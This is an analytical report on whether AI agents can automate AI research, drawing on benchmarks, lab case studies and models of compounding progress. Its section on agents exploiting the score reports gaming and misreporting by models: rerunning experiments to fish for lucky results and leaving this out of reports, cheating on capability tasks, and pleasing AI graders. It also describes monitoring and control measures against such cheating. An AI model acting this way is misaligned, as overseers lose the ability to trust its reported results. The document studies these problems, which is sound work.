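A lower score is better. If the average loss is 3.0 per token and the average token is 4.5 bytes long, the score is 3.0 / (0.693 × 4.5), or about 0.96. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens stops the agent from getting a better score just by cutting the text into smaller pieces.

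Data Science Dojo describes the loop in five steps. With an invented example, they go like this:

1. **Choose an idea.** The agent reads the instructions and the code. It guesses that the learning rate, which controls the size of each change to the weights, falls too early in training.
2. **Write the code.** It edits the line that sets the schedule and saves the new version.
3. **Run the experiment.** The model trains for exactly five minutes.
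4. **Judge the result.** The score improves from 0.998 to 0.996.
5. **Keep or revert.** The agent keeps the change because the score improved. Otherwise it would have restored the old version. Then it chooses another idea.

This allows about 12 experiments an hour, or roughly 100 overnight, as Garry's List points out.

Karpathy left the agent running for about two days on a somewhat larger model and reported that it found around 20 changes that lowered the loss. The changes also worked on a model twice as deep. Together they cut the time to train a model as good as GPT-2 by 11%, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. Several corrected things Karpathy had overlooked, such as badly chosen optimizer settings.

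An 11% gain in code that an expert had already tuned by hand is useful, and it took very little of Karpathy's time. But Karpathy chose the problem, the score and the five-minute training limit beforehand. Because of that limit, the agent discards any change that starts to help only after an hour of training.

### From solved problems to open ones

Early tests of research agents mostly used problems that people had already solved. OpenAI's MLE-bench (2024) consists of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model for a set of data. The best agent in the original paper earned at least a bronze medal in 16.9% of them. For PaperBench (2025), OpenAI asked agents to reproduce 20 published papers from scratch, and the best agent scored 21%. On three of the papers, machine-learning PhDs scored 41% after 48 hours of work, while OpenAI's o1 scored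 27%.

Models are much better now, so those scores are mainly of historical interest. A finding from RE-Bench (2024) remains more relevant. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, gave agents and human experts the same seven research engineering tasks. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high. The agents found the easy improvements quickly and then got stuck, much as sankalp's agent did in the GPU Mode contest.

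The tests from 2026 are closer to real research. According to *AutoTrainess* (2026), PostTrainBench covers the whole process of further training a language model. *FML-bench* (2026) contains 18 research tasks in 10 areas, including continual learning and data efficiency, two of Core Automation's goals. Each task starts from a recognized method in a public codebase. *FML-bench* tested six agent designs on these tasks and found that a more complicated search strategy didn't guarantee better results.

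*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) tested another agent design on the same tasks. That design scored higher than all six others, including AutoResearch, but the gaps between the leading agents were small compared with the variation between repeated runs. A startup could easily spend months on an elaborate agent design without any measurable improvement.

### The nanoGPT speedrun

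The largest public comparison of models is *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August 2026 by the AI company Prime Intellect. The company ran 18 models on a version of the nanoGPT speedrun, a long-running public contest to train a small GPT model efficiently. The goal is to bring the 124-million-parameter GPT model's loss on unseen text down to 3.28 in as few training steps as possible. Agents could change settings such as the optimizer and the training schedule.

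Each agent had eight powerful graphics chips and no internet access, and the longest runs lasted more than a week. All the agents started from a method that needed 3,290 steps, while the best human entry needed 2,600.

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Share of gap closed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 82% | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 54% | 2.9 |
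| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52% | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 36% | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8% | 1.1 |

Fable 5 may have come even closer than the table shows. The starting method qualified for the public leaderboard at 3,250 steps but needed 3,290 to pass Prime Intellect's stricter check. If the human record also needed about 40 more steps to pass that check, Fable 5 closed about 87% of the gap.

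It also kept finding improvements for more than a week, so agents no longer get stuck as early as they did in RE-Bench. Fable 5 is not Anthropic's latest model.

The choice of model mattered more than the software around it. Kimi K3 reached 2,930 steps with one agent program and 2,974 with another. That 44-step difference is smaller than the 54 steps that typically separate two 24-hour runs of the same model and program. Unless Core Automation trains a leading model itself, the quality of its agents may therefore depend largely on which models it can rent.

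#### What the better models did differently

Almost every model found the same winning ideas, but some tested them more carefully than others. Weaker models rejected a whole family of ideas after one bad run, or treated a crash in their own code as proof that an idea was wrong. Grok 4.5 twice lost a useful method because of its own scaling bugs.

Stronger models repeated experiments that had borderline results. They also retried changes that had failed, since a change that does nothing at first might help once other parts of the recipe are different. When Fable 5 could no longer find single changes that helped, it began testing pairs of changes that hurt separately but helped together.

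Prime Intellect gave the agents a slightly too large estimate of the noise in the results. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agents measured the noise themselves instead of trusting the estimate, and these runs were concentrated at the top of the table.

But no run produced a fundamentally new method. The winning ingredients all resembled published ones, and Prime Intellect can't tell whether the speedrun discourages new ideas or the models lack the ability to produce them.

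An earlier experiment suggests that agents benefit from other people's ideas. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026), GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 could read other contestants' submissions. They ran about 10,000 experiments over two weeks, and both beat the human baseline of 2,990 steps, with Opus 4.7 reaching 2,930. In August, without internet access, GPT-5.5 reached only 3,234 steps, but it also had far less computing time, so the lack of access explains only some of the difference.

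By August the best human entry was 2,600, well below the agents' record from May, so people had not run out of ideas for the problem.

### Asking for a new training method

InnovationEval is the closest public test to what Core Automation needs. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) described it in October. Epoch AI, the research group that built the test, asked agents to invent a training technique, then compared their results with those of a recent paper by human researchers that the models had never seen.

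The paper introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours to find a method that beat a strong existing one. They had to come up with ideas, write code, analyze results and keep going until they succeeded or gave up.

Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous assessment, but it made training much slower. The figure fell to 15% when Epoch compared the methods after similar amounts of time and left out gains that broke the rules of the task. The remaining gain seems to have come from copying methods Sol already had access to.

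The models had trouble carrying out a research idea as well as having one. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method from memory, without mentioning where the idea came from. Fable 5.1 also began to implement SDPO but abandoned it after several failed experiments. Fable 5 also fell short of the paper's result when Epoch gave it the text.

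This is fairly strong evidence that agents in mid-2026 couldn't do such projects reliably on their own. But the comparison is harsh, because SDPO is a success that somebody chose to publish. If a good human team with the same budget would find something comparable in one project out of ten, two such teams would both fail 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). Without human teams attempting the same task, nobody can tell from two failures how far the agents are behind people.

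InnovationEval also stops working once a model has trained on the SDPO paper, because it then measures the model's memory. Epoch will therefore need a new unseen paper for each generation of models.

Tests of agents working alone may also measure the wrong thing, since people at Core Automation still choose the direction. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others did in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. But the task had a clear score, so the pilot is weak evidence about projects where people don't know what to aim for.

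### Research judgement

Optimizing a score requires less judgement than deciding what to study or what a result means. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's daily work. No model met the standard for an Epoch employee on any task.

Epoch grades the work by hand against a list of requirements that an employee's work would have to meet. The score is the percentage of requirements the model meets, and Epoch would hand a task over to a model only if it scored 100%. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that an earlier round in October had 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles.

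In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led in October with 65%. In November, Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are about equal on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Claude improved quickly, and the November gap between the two models shows that benchmarks can miss large differences in practical work.

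A score of 82% is further from automation than it sounds. If a task has 10 requirements and a model has an 82% chance of meeting each one independently, it meets all of them only 14% of the time:

0.82^10 ≈ 0.14

A model that met each requirement 98% of the time would succeed 82% of the time. The real figures would differ, because a model that gets one requirement wrong is probably more likely to get others wrong too.

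On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempt and struggled to identify the most important findings. In the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but didn't allow them enough tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about those models' abilities. In a research loop, that mistake would carry over into the next experiment.

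The models also preferred their own work to better work by people. This is a problem for a lab that wants one copy of a model to check another, because the checker may approve mistakes it would have made itself.

Epoch's work is mostly research about AI, which differs from designing new learning algorithms. But both kinds of work need someone to notice when a surprising result might be a mistake.

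### Why checking limits the loop

Tworek expects verification to become the bottleneck, because quick experiments pass so many useless ideas. A second test can help a lot. Suppose agents produce 1,000 ideas for improving a model, and 20 of them really work. A quick experiment catches 80% of the good ideas, but it also wrongly passes 5% of the rest:

real gains: 0.80 × 20 = 16

false gains: 0.05 × 980 = 49

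Three quarters of the ideas that pass are false. Now suppose every idea that passes goes through another test, which is just as accurate and makes its mistakes independently:

| | Real gains | False gains | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 20 | 980 | 2% |
| After one test | 16 | 49 | 25% |
| After two tests | 12.8 | 2.5 | 84% |
| After three tests | 10.2 | 0.1 | 99% |

The second test rejects about three good ideas along with nearly all the false positives. At AutoResearch's pace, testing 1,000 ideas takes about 83 hours, and retesting the 65 that pass adds only about five and a half.

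AutoResearch judges each change by one five-minute run and builds on those that improve the result. If 100 changes have no real effect, the luckiest will still score about 2.5 standard deviations better than average, and the agent may keep it.

Prime Intellect required much more evidence for a record. The agent had to train its method eight times from fixed random starting points, called seeds, and the average loss had to be below 3.27859 instead of 3.28. A method without a real advantage would pass only about once in a thousand tries. The margin implies that the loss typically varies by about 0.0013 from run to run. To detect a real improvement of 0.0005 with confidence, an agent would need around 120 ordinary runs of each version, so it could easily miss small gains that would add up.

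Some agents got around this by comparing the old and new methods on the same seed, after noticing that two runs from the same seed differ far less than runs from different seeds. This made the test more accurate without using more compute.

#### Tests that share a flaw

The table's second test works so well only because its mistakes are independent of the first test's. Suppose 20 of the 49 false gains come from a flaw in how the lab calculates its score, and the second test uses the same calculation. All 20 pass again, and would keep passing however many times the lab repeated the test. About 1.5 of the other 29 also pass. The lab now has 12.8 real gains and 21.5 false ones, so most of its findings are still wrong.

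*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes a practical way to make a second check more independent. Its research agent writes difficult test questions for AI models, and several models attempt them so the agent can see whether they are hard enough. The agent could succeed by finding quirks that confuse those particular models, so the researchers also try the questions on additional models. The agent never sees those results, so it can't tailor its questions to the additional models.

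### Agents that exploit the score

An agent that searches hard for a better score will also find ways to raise it without doing better research. For example, if a lab scores agents on how quickly their code trains a network, an agent could move part of the work to before timing starts. The measured time would fall without the training becoming more efficient.

In InnovationEval, both models reran nearly identical training runs so that luck would raise their scores. The best of ten identical runs typically looks about 1.5 standard deviations better than the average. Both models recognized that this made the result misleading, and Fable 5 wrote in its reasoning that the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its final report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's omitted them. Owen and Bye are unsure how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion.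 Either way, people had to check everything by hand, which removes much of the benefit of automation.

Cheating also makes the models' abilities hard to measure. In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes half the time. According to R&D World, the estimate was about 11.3 hours if METR counted attempts that involved cheating as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a range of uncertainty from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR didn't consider any of the three estimates reliable.

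Newer models haven't clearly solved the problem. In November, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will like, which may not be what the user wanted. The same month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

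Careful design helps prevent cheating. In Prime Intellect's earlier runs, agents had abused the number of samples to pass the statistical test and stopped runs too early. For the August experiment, the company fixed the seeds, locked the scoring program and had another model check every run each hour. After hundreds of reports without any cheating, it turned the monitor off.

Core Automation could protect its own loops in the same way, but each new kind of experiment needs new rules, and people have to find the loopholes first. The speedrun is an easy case because its rules are short and many people have already tried to beat it.

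### From small experiments to large training runs

Even an honest improvement in a small experiment may disappear in a large one. Repeating the small experiment can rule out luck, but it can't show whether the improvement will hold at the larger scale.

Some improvements found on small models also work on larger ones. Karpathy's changes worked on a model twice as deep, and Muon began in the nanoGPT speedrun before Moonshot AI used a version of it at very large scale. Other improvements help less as models grow, as Wen and colleagues found with optimizers. Prime Intellect isn't confident that methods from its speedrun would scale up or that anyone would use them in real training.

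The problem can appear on an even smaller scale. Kimi K3 simulated one step of Muon, which adjusts a grid of numbers so that its main directions all have equal strength. The standard version left some strengths at 0.68 and others at 1.13. Kimi K3 found settings that brought them all within 0.1% of the ideal in the simulation, but in real training those settings raised the loss slightly, from 3.2868 to 3.2890. The evenness measured in the simulation didn't matter much in training. Checking this took one cheap run, but testing an idea on a leading model could cost millions of dollars.

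At the rental price in the earlier estimate for training runs, a run of 10^24 operations costs about $1.4 million. Testing all 65 promising ideas at that size would cost a lab about $90 million, nearly all of Core Automation's first funding round. Each run would still be only a hundredth of the 10^26 operations that most of Anthropic's recent models stayed under. If the lab first retested the 65 ideas in small experiments, only about 15 would remain, and testing those at the larger size would cost about $21 million.

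Speedruns can also hide slowdowns. This one counts steps, so a method that halved the number of steps but made each one take three times as long would score well despite taking longer overall. Sol's method in InnovationEval lost much of its advantage because its steps were slower.

### Tests of a new way to learn

Core Automation wants to replace the current learning process, but these tests are built around it. Agents in AutoResearch and the speedrun train a network from scratch on a fixed body of text, and their score depends on how well the finished network predicts more text. The score doesn't measure how well the network would learn from its users over the following year. An agent in either contest would probably also discard an optimizer like SAM, whose main benefit appears only after further training.

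InnovationEval gives agents more freedom, but SDPO improves reinforcement learning, one of the stages Core Automation wants to go beyond. A perfect score would show that an agent can match a good research paper. Replacing gradient descent would be much harder, and researchers have no recent successful example to use as the hidden answer.

Failure on these tests also isn't strong evidence that agents can't make such a discovery. The models that found new algorithms for 3-SAT and matrix multiplication in October produced original ideas, though in a field where ideas are easier to check. In machine learning, an agent that keeps whatever scores best after five minutes will almost never pursue a radically new method long enough to improve it.

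Core Automation could define a different score, such as how much a model has learned after a month of work without losing its old skills. Each experiment would then take a month. The lab could run many at once, but an agent that waited for each result before choosing its next idea would get through 12 experiments a year instead of 12 an hour. To go faster, the lab would need a short test that reliably predicts the result of the long one, and finding that test is also a research problem.

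## Whether automating a lab's research makes it faster

Several large labs already hand much of their research to agents, and their records are better evidence about Core Automation's plan than any single test. Anthropic is the best-documented case. Its models have recently improved about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI. A small lab can't count on the same gain, since Anthropic has far more chips and can use its strongest models before anyone else.

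### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for improving computer code, has some of the clearest measured savings. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how it works. A programmer writes instructions, a first version of the code and an evaluator, a program that scores each new version. Language models propose changes, and the best-scoring correct versions go into a database that supplies the starting points for the next round. The system is also designed to keep a variety of programs, which makes it less likely than sankalp's agent to discard designs that start out slow.

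According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), Google used AlphaEvolve to find a better rule for assigning jobs to machines, which recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. AlphaEvolve also made an important kernel used to train Gemini 23% faster.

The second saving is much smaller as a share of the whole training run. Google DeepMind reported in its 2025 announcement of AlphaEvolve that Gemini's training time fell by 1%. Making a kernel 23% faster saves about a fifth of its time, so the kernel would have to take up about 5% of the run to produce that result.

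These savings are solid because Google measured them in systems it actually uses. But they are savings in computing costs and don't show that Google finds new ideas any faster. They are also worth most to a company with an enormous number of chips. For a startup that spent $50 million a year on computing, a 0.7% saving would be worth $350,000. *ResearchEVO* (2026) says that only a handful of industrial labs have the computing power to reproduce AlphaEvolve's results.

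### How much faster Anthropic has become

Anthropic has published more about automating its own research than most labs, starting with *When AI builds itself* in June 2026. The figures released since then look inconsistent, mainly because they measure different things.

| Figure | What it measures | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 8 times | Code merged per day in spring 2026, compared with 2021–2024 | Count of code |
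| About 12 times | How much internal models speed up researchers | Informal staff estimates |
| 26% | Share of research and development work that Claude led in August | Index based partly on Claude's own ratings |
| 1.9 times | Growth of Anthropic's capability index, compared with its earlier rate | Measured result |

#### Counts of code

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. This is weak evidence that the work got faster, because even a share of 100% would save no time if people took as long to check the code as they used to take to write it.

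The eightfold increase in code is more informative. Kwa, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, put the figure into several standard economic models (Kwa 2026). All implied that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output, if the new code was as useful and concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions.

Suppose a researcher used to split the day evenly between coding and other work, and each hour of other work needed code that took an hour to write. If coding became instant, the researcher could spend the whole day on other work and would need twice as much code. An eightfold rise is far more than that, so either agents also sped up the other work, or researchers now use more code for each idea, including code that wasn't worth writing before. A commenter on Kwa's post raised the second possibility, that a team might test many more ideas without finding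 good ones any more often.

#### Staff estimates

The estimate of about 12 times comes from Anthropic's staff, and people can be badly wrong about their own productivity. In METR's 2025 randomized trial, experienced open-source developers thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved a lot since, but people may not have become better at judging how much they help. METR (2026) also found that an earlier Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse.

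Anthropic's estimates were lower than its staff's. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible.

#### The measured acceleration

METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic from the inside. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. It held around 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

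Their main measure was AECI, the capability index in Kaplan's charts. Since October 2025 it has grown 1.9 times as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores give 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. METR says this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

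Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If that share applies to the whole increase from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

That is the best available evidence that automating a lab's research makes the lab faster. But it is an estimate for one company, and METR had no comparison group working without AI. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check that part of the case. The index also mostly covers well-defined tasks and barely reflects learning after deployment.

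### OpenAI's automated research intern

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that it was plausible the company would have an "intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026).

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) declared the goal met on September 6. It defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and announced the result itself.

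In November, OpenAI published another report with more detailed results. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents' success rates rose between March and October:

| Time the task would take a person | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These rates count only tasks that agents finished without anyone stepping in. Part of the increase may have come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate.

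The longest tasks in the table are still shorter than "a few days". If a three-day project consisted of three independent day-long tasks, each with a 35% chance of success, an agent would finish the whole project unaided only about 4% of the time:

0.35^3 ≈ 0.04

The agent could do much better if a person corrected it after each day. OpenAI's definition allows such corrections, so the claim is believable, but the agent would be an intern that needs frequent supervision. Even in OpenAI's September figures, people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

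Performance also varied greatly by type of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model for its users). This is a serious weakness for Core Automation, because a radically new architecture would need new inference code, and agents would have fewer examples to copy.

#### More activity and more ideas

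In October, OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. This measures activity, so eight hours spent on a bad idea count as much as eight hours spent on a good one. Experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but OpenAI's available computing power had grown a lot too.

OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind such figures. It sampled ideas from GPT-6 Astra's development, and staff credited those ideas to people, but they said Codex had helped generate key insights about pretraining for GPT-6.2 Astra. If so, agents have begun to contribute to the part of research where Tworek said they were weak, and counts of runtime would not measure that kind of contribution.

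In answer to a hypothetical question in the November report, the median researcher said they would trade 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. If the trade left the team equally productive, each remaining person would be doing about 1.7 times as much work (1 / 0.6). This rough estimate still rests on staff opinion, but it is far below the 12 times that people at Anthropic reported informally.

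### Why a tenfold speed-up shrinks

Suppose one turn of the research loop takes ten days, and agents learn to do eight days' worth of it ten times faster. Those eight days shrink to 0.8, but the other two days stay the same. The loop now takes 2.8 days, so it is about 3.6 times as fast. The general formula, known as Amdahl's law, is

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

where p is the share of the original time that gets faster and s is how much faster it gets. With p = 0.8 and s = 10, the answer is 3.6. Even infinitely fast agents would make the loop only five times as fast.

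Suppose a lab's research loop takes ten days, five of them spent waiting for training runs. Even if automation cut the other five days to nothing, the loop would only be twice as fast. If agents do four days of that other work ten times faster and a person still needs one day to judge the results, the loop takes 6.4 days, and the lab is only about 1.6 times as fast.

The formula can also be applied to Anthropic's figure of 26%. The index weights tasks by how long they would take people, so if the work that Claude led had taken no time at all, the rest would still have taken 74% of the time, for a speed-up of about 1.35 times. Any larger gain in August must have come from AI helping with work that people still led.

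As Claude wrote more code at Anthropic, human code review became the bottleneck, according to The Next Web. Core Automation would probably run into the same problem, since Tworek expects checking to become the slowest step.

A lab can partly get around the limit by running several loops at once. While one model trains, the agents can prepare the next experiment. The lab then finishes more experiments per month, even if each one takes as long as before, but only if it has enough chips to train several models at once. Running loops in parallel helps less when each experiment depends on the result of the last one.

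### What faster researchers add up to

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues from METR's result that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers' work by much more than that, because their work is only one input to progress.

Cotra's argument has three steps. First, models improve because labs find better methods and use more training compute. If methods normally contribute 60% of the progress and compute 40%, then doubling the rate of progress while compute grows at its old rate requires methods to contribute 160% of the old total, about 2.7 times their previous contribution. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times.

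Second, researchers need chips to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally:

rate of discovery ∝ √(labour × compute)

With compute unchanged, making discovery 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much labour.

Third, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra therefore raises her estimate to perhaps ten times as much research labour, which is close to what Anthropic's staff reported. The agreement is encouraging, but it isn't strong evidence, because both numbers are very uncertain and hers depends on the square-root formula.

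By this calculation, a lab could make every researcher ten times as productive and still have its models improve only twice as fast, which is discouraging for Core Automation.

### When the gains compound

Core Automation hopes that better agents will speed up the research that improves them. This feedback always helps, but progress keeps accelerating only if the speedup from each improvement more than makes up for new ideas becoming harder to find.

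Suppose agents do all of a lab's research on a fixed number of chips, and the lab discovers a method that doubles its software efficiency. It can now run twice as many equally capable agents. If the next doubling takes 1.6 times as much work as the last, the lab will finish it in 80% of the time the last one took (1.6 / 2 = 0.8), so progress speeds up. If it takes 2.5 times as much work, the lab will need 25% longer, so progress slows down even though efficiency still doubles.

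Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, use a number called r to describe this. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total amount of research ever done on it doubles. Once agents do all the research, each doubling takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1.

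Eth and Davidson reviewed evidence on past improvements in AI software and concluded that r could well be above 1. In a follow-up that year, Davidson and Tom Houlden used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 with a middle value of 1.2. If the first doubling took 12 months, the formula gives these times:

| r | Second doubling | Fifth doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 34 months | 64 years |
| 1.2 | 11 months | 8 months |
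| 3.6 | 7 months | 7 weeks |

The range therefore includes both stagnation and an explosion. It is hard to narrow because nobody can measure all the research behind past improvements, and the next ideas may be easier or harder to find than the last ones.

The formula also doesn't fully apply to labs where researchers still choose the direction, as they do at Core Automation, because doubling the number of agents doesn't double the number of people who can direct them.

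Anthropic's acceleration doesn't prove compounding either. A one-time improvement in tools could double the rate of progress and leave it there. Compounding would require the rate to keep rising because of successive improvements made by AI. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the estimated speed-up rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 once it included newer internal models. That increase is consistent with compounding, but it is small compared with the uncertainty in either figure.

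### Whether chips hold research back

The models above give different results for a lab that gets much more research labour but no more chips. In the waiting example, the lab can at most double its speed, whereas Cotra's square-root formula puts no upper limit on the speedup.

Economists describe the difference with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is 0, labour and compute work only in fixed proportions, like drivers and taxis, so extra drivers are useless. If σ is 1, extra labour always helps, but each addition helps less. Above 1, the two can replace each other fairly easily. One standard formula gives the rate of research as

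rate = (½ L^ρ + ½ C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

L is labour and C is experiment compute, both measured relative to their starting amounts. With C fixed at 1, the formula gives these speed-ups:

| σ | 10 times as much labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | No limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | No limit |

The row for 0.5 is identical to the example in which a lab spends half its time waiting.

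Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ, which measures how easily compute and researchers substitute for each other, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In that period, compute became cheaper relative to researchers' salaries. If labs responded by buying far more compute per researcher, the two are probably good substitutes.

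Their basic model gave an elasticity of 2.58. But results from a small model may not hold for a large one, so they fitted a second model that accounted for the growing size of frontier models. It gave −0.10, which is effectively zero. According to the table, ten times as much labour would make research 4.6 times as fast under the first estimate and no faster under the second. Data from four labs over eleven years are not enough to decide between the two estimates, and nearly all the data come from before agents could do useful research.

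Davidson argues in a 2025 essay that compute is probably a weaker bottleneck than it looks. Better researchers could choose more informative experiments, stop bad ones early and learn more from small models. He also points out that frontier training runs have grown so quickly that labs can run fewer experiments near that size, yet algorithmic progress hasn't obviously slowed. But his later work on improvements that help only in large runs suggests the opposite.

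METR's assessment supports the view that automating research makes it faster. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, and a doubling of Anthropic's progress would be hard to explain if extra research labour were useless. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz complains, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning.

An episode at OpenAI suggests that chips are still scarce. In August, new security rules restricted where researchers could run the Astra model. The share of chips assigned to Astra-class reinforcement learning fell by 59% the following week, but work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. Researchers evidently had plenty of other experiments ready to run, even though OpenAI has far more chips than any startup. OpenAI also expects compute to matter more as agents remove other bottlenecks.

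### What a small lab gains

Core Automation's clearest advantage is having fewer people to coordinate. A team of 20 contains 190 pairs of people who might need to talk, while an organization of 2,000 contains about 2 million. Large labs avoid most of those conversations by dividing into teams, but then they need managers, meetings and approvals. By Amdahl's law, the resulting delays matter more as agents speed up everything else. If approvals take two days of a large lab's ten-day loop, agents can make the loop at most five times faster, even if they do the rest instantly.

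In one of Anthropic's scenarios for the future, companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000, according to The Decoder. Core Automation's plan depends on something like that, but no lab has achieved it.

A new lab can also design its codebase for agents from the first day. It has no old products to maintain, and it can test a new architecture without having to fit it into software that thousands of people built around transformers.

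The models of compounding progress suggest another advantage. Doubling the total amount of research takes much less effort in a new field than in a mature one. Suppose a new architecture has had 20 researcher-years of work and is still eight times less efficient than the transformer. Catching up would take three doublings of efficiency. If r is 1.2, this requires 2.5 doublings of the total research, or about 93 more researcher-years. A team of 20 would need almost five years.

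If agents made the team ten times as productive and compute didn't matter, the team would need less than six months to catch up. With Cotra's square-root formula, the same agents would make research only 3.2 times as fast, and catching up would take about a year and a half. In either case, investors who would probably abandon the project without automation might wait for it.

But these numbers are invented, and the transformer will keep improving. If the large labs tripled its efficiency every year, it would be about five times more efficient by the end of that year and a half, and Core Automation would only have caught up with the version from the start of that period. The company therefore needs an idea that improves much faster than the transformer, or one that does something a transformer can't.

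### What a small lab lacks

Automation doesn't necessarily help a small lab catch up, because its rivals are automating too. Suppose a large lab has 50 times as many researchers as Core Automation and 100 times as much experiment compute. Under the square-root formula, it makes discoveries about 71 times as fast:

√(50 × 100) ≈ 71

If agents make everyone at both labs ten times as productive, the ratio is still 71. Core Automation would narrow the gap only if its agents helped it more than its rivals' agents helped them. This model treats all research as interchangeable, so it understates the chances of a lab looking for one unusual idea. But it supports Tworek's view that a new lab can't win by doing the same research as the large ones.

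The large labs may also have better tools. Outsiders can't rent a lab's strongest internal models, and the signs of acceleration at Anthropic are clearest when those models are included. Mink adds in *OpenAI's research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage* that large labs can afford to use far more of them.

According to OpenAI's figures, its median researcher used agents worth $2,400 a day in October, at the prices it charges customers. If 20 people at Core Automation did the same for 250 days a year, they would spend $12 million. The heaviest users at OpenAI reached $23,000 a day, and 20 people working like that would spend $115 million a year, more than Core Automation's first funding round. OpenAI can supply its own researchers without paying a profit margin, while Core Automation would have to pay to rent models and also pay for the chips to test its researchers'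 ideas.

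## Safety questions about a lab that automates itself

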